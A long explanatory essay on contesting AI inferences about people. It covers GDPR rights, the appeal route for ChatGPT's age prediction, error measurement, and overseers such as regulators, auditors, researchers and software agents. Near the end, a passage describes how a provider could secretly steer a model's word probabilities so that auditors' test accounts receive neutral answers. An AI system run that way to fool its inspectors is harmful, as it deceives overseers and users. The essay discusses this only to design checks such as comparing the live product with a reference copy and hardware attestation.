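*Nowak* (2017) concerned a trainee accountant who had failed an examination. The examiner's comments counted as his personal data, but the Court explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An examination records what a candidate knew on the day, so his wrong answers were accurate data and he could not correct them afterwards. He could have demanded rectification if the organisers had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of his pages, or if the comments did not accurately record what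 the examiner thought.

By this reasoning, a record that Alice scored 43 may be accurate even if the score is a poor guide to whether she will pay her phone bill. She can use Article 16 if the company recorded the wrong income or attached someone else's score to her name. If she disputes the judgement itself, she can add a statement to that effect, but Article 16 may not oblige the company to change it. For that she would have to contest the decision under Article 22 or rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

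Correcting an input does not automatically reverse a decision that relied on it. Alice should therefore ask the company both to correct its record of her income and to decide again. Under Article 18, she can generally require the company to stop using a disputed fact while checking it.

### Appealing an age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's age prediction is a good test of these ideas because millions of people use the product and each prediction has a right answer, the user's actual age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the signals include the topics of conversation, the times of use, patterns of use over time, the age of the account and the age the user has stated. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

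When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer settings by default. An adult may therefore be given the version for teenagers even if the system has not concluded that she is a minor. If she contests this, she is disputing the default as much as an inference about her.

According to OpenAI, the teenage version reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also limits some features and shows no advertisements. The version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes additions such as break reminders and a study mode that gives hints instead of answers.

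An adult appeals in these steps:

1. She responds to the notice that her account has moved to the teenage version, or starts from her account settings, although verification is not available for every account.
2. She goes to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.
3. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the selfie or document, which it deletes within seven days.
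4. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage protections and stops running age prediction on her account.

When a user appeals OpenAI's estimate that she is under 18, the appeal creates new data about her. OpenAI may end up with her verified date of birth, while another company briefly holds an image of her face or passport. If she verifies her age with a selfie, she may only be replacing an inference from her behaviour with one from her face. An adult who looks young might need to show a document as well.

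404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that the company considers worthwhile. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults whom the system had placed in the teenage version worried that appealing could compromise their privacy.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe a model procedure with six elements: a decision, notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and a review. OpenAI provides most of these to an adult whose account it has moved. The explanation is the weakest element, because it lists signals in general and not the ones that counted against her. The review relies on other evidence instead of examining the prediction, which is reasonable for age but would not work for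 an inference that no document can settle.

The burden of proof also falls on the user. That is easier to defend here than for a credit refusal, since an adult misclassified as a minor can still use the chatbot, while a child misclassified as an adult may come to harm. Article 22 may not apply, because an adult who can still use the chatbot with content limits may not be affected significantly enough. Article 16 fits better. OpenAI could argue that a record reading "predicted under 18" accurately describes its prediction, so an adult should ask OpenAI to correct the age category it acts on. The help page also gives an email address for users who object to age prediction itself.

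### What appeals reveal about errors

A provider might count successful appeals to find out how often its system is wrong. To see the problem with this, suppose 1,000,000 adults use a chatbot, the system misjudges 1 per cent of them as minors, 30 per cent of those appeal, and every appeal succeeds:

misjudged adults: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

corrected after an appeal: 10,000 × 0.30 = 3,000

still misjudged: 10,000 − 3,000 = 7,000

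The appeals suggest an error rate of 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the true rate. Appeals alone are not enough to work out the true rate, because there would also be 3,000 successful appeals if the system misjudged 3 per cent of adults and only a tenth of the people it misjudged appealed.

The provider could instead recruit adults to prove their age for a test, then run the prediction on their accounts. If the system misjudged 100 of 10,000 volunteers, the estimated error rate would be 1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Users who verified their age after an appeal would be a poor substitute, since many did so because the system had misjudged them.

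The people who appeal may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the 10,000 misjudged adults have a passport to hand, and that 50 per cent of them appeal but only 10 per cent of the others do. The provider receives 2,500 appeals from people with passports and 500 from people without, so the system appears to make five times as many errors among people with passports, although it makes the same number in both groups. If the system learned from successful appeals, as in Walmsley's third proposal, it would mostly learn to stop misjudging people with passports, who were already better able to correct it.

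Errors in a person's favour can be even less visible. A fifteen-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult gets fewer restrictions and has little reason to complain. The Decoder relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults and that roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, which would mean about 12 million minors were misclassified.

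The Youth AI Safety Institute found the same kind of error in a test published in October 2026. It registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may lack some signals that a real teenager's account would provide, but an explicit statement of age is about as clear a signal as possible.

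OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a minor whose account has wrongly moved to the adult version can select "I'm under 18" and verify their age. A parent who has linked accounts can encourage the child to do this but cannot do it for them.

Interviews suggest some reasons why people who are unhappy with a decision might not appeal. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with varying knowledge of AI who had rented out their homes. The researchers asked them to imagine that a risk-scoring system designed for Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting, and to say what they would contest, how they would put their case and what information they would need.

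Participants wanted to discuss the information with officials or outside advisers such as lawyers, because a written explanation alone would not be enough. They also wanted support from the organisation and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for the decision. An online form provides none of this. Yurrita and colleagues add that people may want to contest a system's goals, its data sources or whether automation should be used at all. A button marked "Verify age" gives them no way to raise these objections.

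The study shows what people think they would need, but its participants were imagining a decision by a system the city had not deployed. It does not show how many people would appeal or whether more support would raise the number. A provider could test this by offering a random half of affected users a conversation with a staff member and comparing how many in each half appeal.

### Following a correction through the system

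A successful challenge may correct an error in only one of the places where it is stored. If Alice deletes the memory entry that wrongly says she has diabetes, the error could remain in several other places.

| Where the error may remain | What the provider has to do | How Alice can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entry | Correct the entry and stop the system from recreating it | Look at the memory page and a new data export, then look again some weeks later |
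| Derived inferences | Delete or redo everything that relied on the entry | Make an access request and look for related inferences |
| Model state | Remove the false statement from the text the model receives | Compare repeated answers from before and after the correction |
| Copies held by others | Tell every recipient about the correction | Ask the provider who the recipients are, then send each an access request |

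The stored entry is the easiest to change, but ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations. If Alice's conversation about her friend remains, the system may repeat the mistake. She could delete that conversation or add an entry stating that the illness is her friend's. A provider that erases every trace of an error can recreate it from the same data, so it should normally keep a record of the correction. OpenAI's age procedure handles this well because once an adult has verified her age, her late-night use no longer risks another wrong prediction.

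Derived inferences are harder to find. A system might have inferred from the diabetes entry that Alice prefers low-sugar recipes and worries about her health. Neither inference contains the word "diabetes", so a search for that word would miss both. The provider can remove them reliably only if it recorded which entries each inference came from, as Monteiro and colleagues did in their research tool.

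The model's activations are usually a smaller problem, because the model recomputes them from the text it receives. Editing them directly would not last, but correcting the text changes them in every later conversation. If the provider has already trained a model on the conversation, however, correcting the memory entry does not change that model's weights. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their data used to improve models, but this does not undo earlier training.

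Alice can test whether the correction changed the chatbot's answers by asking for a dinner suggestion 20 times before the correction and 20 times after it, each time in a new conversation. Suppose 12 of the first 20 suggestions are low in sugar and only 3 of the second 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time. She should also ask 20 times with memory off, to get a baseline for how often the chatbot suggests low-sugar dinners. If the number after the correction is still well above that baseline, something derived from the old entry probably remains.

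Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name the recipients if the person asks. But a recipient may have drawn its own conclusions from the data and passed those on. The person would then have to trace the error from one company to the next, relying on the records each company had kept.

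An adult who has successfully appealed an age prediction can check some of these places herself. Her settings should show the right category, and the teenage restrictions should disappear after a short delay. She should also look for memory entries such as "User is in secondary school", because OpenAI's help page does not describe removing other conclusions the system may have drawn about her age. She cannot check from her account whether Persona has deleted her selfie. Persona can tell her that it has, but verifying this would require inspecting its systems.

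## Having someone else inspect the system

Alice cannot walk into Persona's offices to check whether the company has deleted her selfie, but a data protection authority can, because the GDPR lets it demand access to a company's premises, equipment and personal data. Such an authority is a proxy overseer, meaning it inspects a system on someone else's behalf. Auditors, researchers, unions and consumer groups can also do this, and software could do some of it. These overseers differ in how much they can see and whether they can act on Alice's own case.

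| Proxy | What it can see | Who pays | Whom it answers to | Can it fix one person's case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Any records and systems it needs for an investigation | The state | The courts | Yes, by ordering correction or deletion |
| Paid auditor | Data and premises relevant to the platform's legal duties | The platform | The platform, though regulators and the public read the report | No |
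| Researcher with legal access | The data a regulator approved for one project | A university or research funder | The regulator and the university | No |
| Union or consumer group | What members share and what a court orders a company to disclose | Members or donors | Members or a board | Sometimes, through a complaint or lawsuit |
| Software agent | What the user's accounts show and what companies send her | The user or the agent's maker | The user in principle, its maker in practice | Only by sending requests and appeals |

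The authority has the strongest powers of the five and can look at records the company would never show Alice. She can complain to it free of charge, but the process may take years. In CK's credit case, the Austrian authority ordered an explanation, but the dispute was still in the courts more than five years after a ruling in her favour became final.

Authorities can also act on patterns that no individual could detect. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Sensible Grindr-Daten* that Xandr, an advertising technology company owned by Microsoft, faces the largest data protection fine in Norway's history. Xandr had passed sensitive data about users of Grindr, a gay dating app, to many other advertising companies. Users could not have seen these transfers in the app, and any recipient could infer their sexual orientation from the data.

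The authorities may also gain more oversight of recommender systems. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's authorities coordinate their work, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which raise concerns about the accuracy and transparency of recommender systems' inferences. The guidelines do not rule out that showing someone particular content could count as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences are serious. If courts held that it did, some users could contest what a feed showed them. The guidelines also tell platforms to stop collecting and processing data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled feed on. Alice can see that her feed has changed, but only someone with access to the platform's systems can check whether the profiling has stopped.

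### What outputs, logs and weights can show

An inspector's findings depend on their access. With black-box access, they can only ask the system questions and observe its answers. They can see what the system did to real people if they have logs and stored records, and they can study the model itself if they have its weights and activations.

| Access | Tests it allows | What the tests miss |
|---|---|---|
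| Outputs | Paired accounts, repeated questions | Inferences that change nothing the tester can see |
| Logs and stored records | Recalculating a score, comparing groups of users, tracing who received an inference | Anything the provider did not record |
| Weights and activations | Probes, steering, searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour | What happened to a particular person, unless the inspector also has her data |

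*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. AI systems are also easy to query repeatedly. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who see only a system's outputs miss too much. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal representations and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Documents about how a developer built and deployed the system also help the auditor decide what to test.

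Rare behaviour shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to a fraction *f* of users, and an auditor tests *n* profiles drawn at random from the real user population. The chance of including at least one affected profile is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the chatbot targets 2 per cent of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an auditor needs about 150 test profiles for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that it targets. If it targets one user in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. The auditor must also recognise the bad advice when it appears. An auditor with access to the logs could search all the conversations instead.

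The case for more access is even stronger for inferences about people. If a provider infers that Alice is pregnant and sells the inference without changing its answers to her, an auditor cannot discover this by querying the chatbot. With access to the weights, the auditor could establish that the model can infer pregnancy, but would still need the provider's logs to find out whether it did so for Alice and who received the result.

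Source code has similar limits. In his slides *Contestability*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that access to code may be necessary to contest a decision but is not sufficient. He says a challenger also needs at least the training data, which may contain other people's private information.

### Paid audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the year before the audit. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations.

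On paper, an auditor could therefore examine logs, models and user profiles. The main limit is that the auditor only has to determine whether the platform met its duties under the Act. A platform can meet its duty to offer a non-profiled feed while holding thousands of false inferences about its users. Solarova and colleagues found that some of the first auditors checked whether a control existed but didn't measure what it did.

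The 2026 audit reports were still coming out at the start of December. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution that neither these reports nor the platforms' own risk assessments establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

An auditor can reject the reasoning of the platform that pays it, but the platform may not change its policy in response. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. The next year, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. FTI disagreed and again rated it non-compliant.

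Only a regulator can turn such a finding into a penalty. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes preliminary findings by the European Commission against Pornhub and three other pornography sites. The Commission criticised their risk assessments and their reliance on users declaring their own age. It also fined the shopping platform Temu 200 million euros. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined the risks of its own service, including whether its recommender system amplified illegal products. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a well-written assessment without tests of the platform's own system.

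ChatGPT will soon face these audits too. The Commission has designated it a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The Act has no category for large AI services, so it is not yet clear how far an audit of ChatGPT as a search engine would cover its memory or age prediction.

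### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to a large platform's data. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, they can ask the platform directly for data that are publicly accessible in its interface, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), fully open only since October 2025, they can apply through a national regulator for data that are not public. The second route matters more for studying inferences because platforms do not publish the profiles they infer about users.

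So far, researchers have obtained very little through it. In May, a Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

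One refused request shows what regulators demand. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, refused on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, explain that the application failed on five of seven counts:

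- The team had not proved its status as researchers, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.
- It had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
- It had not justified the data and periods it asked for.
- It had not explained sufficiently what it would publish and how it would protect personal data.

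The applicants accept much of the blame because they applied before the regulators issued guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers and security staff. The process is strict for good reason, since the data could reveal a great deal about millions of people. But it favours large universities, and a study that takes months to approve cannot help someone with an urgent problem. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can also end access after approval if researchers no longer meet the conditions.

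Enforcement has so far concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, including 40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision. X granted no applications for data access in the first five months, and in May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent. It told the Commission that three employees handled the applications part-time. X also banned researchers from scraping public data, meaning collecting it automatically, and the Commission found that this ban directly contradicted Article 40(12). Researchers can qualify without a university post or an address in the EU, and those who qualify may scrape without asking the platform first.

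The decision makes it easier for researchers to study what X shows people, but gives them no access to what X has inferred about those people. The European Commission's case against TikTok and Meta doesn't provide that access either. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerns inadequate access to public data, along with Meta's procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation. Meta has since made binding commitments on reporting and challenges, but *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, lists none on researcher access.

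### Pooling access requests

People can sometimes gather their own evidence by combining the data they each get from access requests. Suppose a ride-hailing company predicts which drivers will accept a low fare and offers them less. A driver sees only his own offers, so he cannot tell whether he is in the low-fare group. If he and his colleagues pool their records, they can compare fares for similar trips.

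They would need a lot of records. For a difference *δ* between two groups whose fares have a standard deviation of *σ*, an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent level takes about

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

offers per group. If fares per kilometre vary by 20 per cent and the groups differ by 2 per cent, that is 1,570 offers each. Offers to one driver resemble one another, so the records should come from many drivers. The union also needs to know how the company sorted them. If it has to guess the groups from drivers' past behaviour, it will put some drivers in the wrong one and underestimate the difference.

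The Amsterdam ruling against Uber and Ola gave drivers part of what such a comparison requires. A driver could use the disclosed data to look for errors in his record, and a union could use information about the automated systems to decide what to compare. But the disclosure order did not establish that any fare was unfair, so drivers who wanted higher pay would still have had to negotiate or sue again.

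A group can also win a change in the decisions themselves. Bellovin cites *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan denied Walter Barry and others welfare because a database wrongly listed outstanding arrest warrants against them. They sued together, and a federal appeals court ruled that the state had denied them due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires of governments. Although the database did not use AI, people misjudged by an AI system could make the same argument, but only against a government. Drivers in dispute with a private company would need another legal basis.

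### Software agents as overseers

A software agent could do much of the routine work for a person. It could send access requests to dozens of companies every six months, compare the replies with earlier ones, and notify the person when a new category appears in their profile. It could also run tests that ask the same question repeatedly, which the person would find tedious. California law already lets consumers appoint an authorised agent to make requests for them.

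Some of the tools exist. The Reflective Layer shows what a model could infer from someone's conversations, and Scott and Jahangir have helped to build a public library of Digital Services Act reports that AI assistants can search. An agent could search it for what auditors wrote about an app before Alice installs it. But the library's search matches exact words, so a query for "inferred interests" would miss a passage about "predicted preferences", and the agent might wrongly report that the auditors had found nothing.

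An agent that inspects a system for a user has no more legal power than the user. It cannot open a company's logs, and it can mistake a refusal to answer for a sign that the company has no data. It should test feeds from separate accounts so that its tests do not alter the user's own feed. If it sends too many requests, a company may be able to refuse them as excessive.

The agent also builds its own user model. To look for wrong inferences about Alice's health, it needs information about her health, and its maker may have reasons to use that information. An agent that runs on her device and earns nothing from advertisers would reduce this risk. It should also keep a log of what it sends and ask her before it reveals anything new.

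### Privacy and divided loyalties

Every proxy has a version of this privacy problem. To check an inference about whether Alice is pregnant, an inspector has to see the inference and know the truth, so an inspection meant to protect her privacy reveals private information about her to another stranger.

The inspector can often answer a narrower question with less data. To find out whether a company infers pregnancy at all, an authority can read the field names in the company's database without opening anyone's record. To measure how often the inference is wrong, it can recruit volunteers who agree to say whether they are pregnant. It needs Alice's record only to resolve her case. Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers who obtain sensitive data under Article 40 may be unable to share it with peer reviewers.

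A proxy may also want something different from the person it represents. An auditor may hope the platform will hire it again. Researchers need results they can publish, so a common but unsurprising error may not interest them. An authority with a small staff may prefer a case that affects millions to one that affects Alice badly. Even members of a union can disagree, because if pooled records show that a company pays some drivers more for the same trip, a campaign for equal fares could cost those drivers money. A person should first ask what the proxy plans to do with a finding, and whether she can take it elsewhere if the proxy drops the case.

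### Whether the inspected system is the deployed one

An inspector with full access to a model's weights can still miss what determines its answers, because the provider might alter them with other software in the live product. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, uses the term "inference attribution problem" for the difficulty of tracing an answer to one part of such a system.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing among the words. Extra software can change these probabilities just before the choice. Let *P*(*w*) be the model's probability for word *w*, *s*(*w*) a score from the extra software and *λ* the strength of the intervention. The product then uses

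*Q*(*w*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*λs*(*w*))

Suppose Alice asks for a budgeting app, and the model gives apps A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A provider paid by A's developer could add 0.47 to A's score and subtract 0.92 from B's. With *λ* = 1, the probabilities become 0.5 × e^0.47 ≈ 0.8 for A and 0.5 × e^−0.92 ≈ 0.2 for B. A different model, trained to prefer A, could produce the same probabilities without extra software.

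Camargo proves that this works in general. For any set of target probabilities *Q* that gives no weight to words the model would never use, the provider can choose

*s*(*w*) = (1/*λ*) × log(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*))

and the product will match *Q* exactly. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell whether the preference comes from the model or from software added later. The strength *λ* can also depend on the user. A provider could steer hard when it infers that someone is receptive and hardly at all otherwise, so an auditor's new account might get neutral answers while Alice gets the steered ones.

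The paper is conceptual, and Camargo does not claim that any major provider does this secretly. The proof covers only the general case, and an inspector who has the model's weights, its word probabilities or the provider's code can still rule out many explanations.

If an auditor has a reference copy of the model, the simplest check is to put the same questions to both the copy and the live product. By the formula used earlier for feeds, about 36 answers from each are enough to distinguish a preference of 50 per cent from one of 80 per cent. The comparison would not show the cause of a difference, which could be another version of the model, hidden instructions or different settings. But the auditor would know that findings about the copy may not apply to the product. To catch steering that depends on the user, volunteers should run the same comparison from their own accounts, with the copy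 given the same memories and past conversations.

Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. Camargo proposes that providers run their systems on hardware that can attest to what it is running. The hardware would sign a record containing the time and a hash of each component, including the weights, the steering software and the settings. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would hash the inspected files, and anyone could then compare those hashes with the ones from the live system. Signed logs would record later changes, which matters because a provider can alter the steering software without releasing a new model.

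Attestation shows that the declared system ran, but not that the system is fair or lawful. The value of attestation also depends on which components the record covers. If a separate program reads Alice's conversation and sends an inference to an advertiser, the chatbot's record could be accurate without including that program.

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. But for large language models, generating such a proof takes much more computation than generating the answer. A provider could instead commit to all its answers and then prove a random sample of them. If it had secretly altered 2 per cent of the answers, a sample of 150 would give an inspector a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The proof would have to cover hidden instructions and stored memories as well as the weights. Like attestation, it would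 not reveal a second program that used the same data.

### Choosing a proxy

The choice depends on which of the four questions is still open.

1. *Does a reading exist?* Alice or her software agent should start with an access request. If the company denies holding an inference and she has reason to doubt it, or if she does not know which company to ask, she should complain to a data protection authority. For scores that the company discards, the authority should examine the running system, because the stored records will be empty.
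2. *What does it say?* If a company refuses to disclose an inference because of trade secrets, she can ask an authority or court to inspect it, as the judgment in CK's case allows. If the inference exists only in a model's activations, the authority will need an expert with the weights and the conversation. Auditors and researchers rarely help here, because they do not report on individuals.
3. *Is it right?* If a document can prove the truth, Alice can appeal without a proxy. To measure a system's overall error rate, a researcher or auditor should test it on volunteers. If nobody can establish the truth, as with an emotion, a proxy should ask whether the company may draw the inference at all.
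4. *What is it used for?* To see whether an inference changes a feed or a chatbot's answers, a researcher or software agent can compare outputs. If the concern is that a company treats workers or customers unequally, a union or consumer group can pool their records. Only someone with access to logs, usually an authority, can trace an inference that the company passed to others.

Alice should ask whichever proxy she chooses which version of the system it inspected, when, and how it checked that users were getting the same version. An overseer who commissions the inspection should put these questions in the contract or order, because the provider may no longer have the old version by the time anyone disputes the result.
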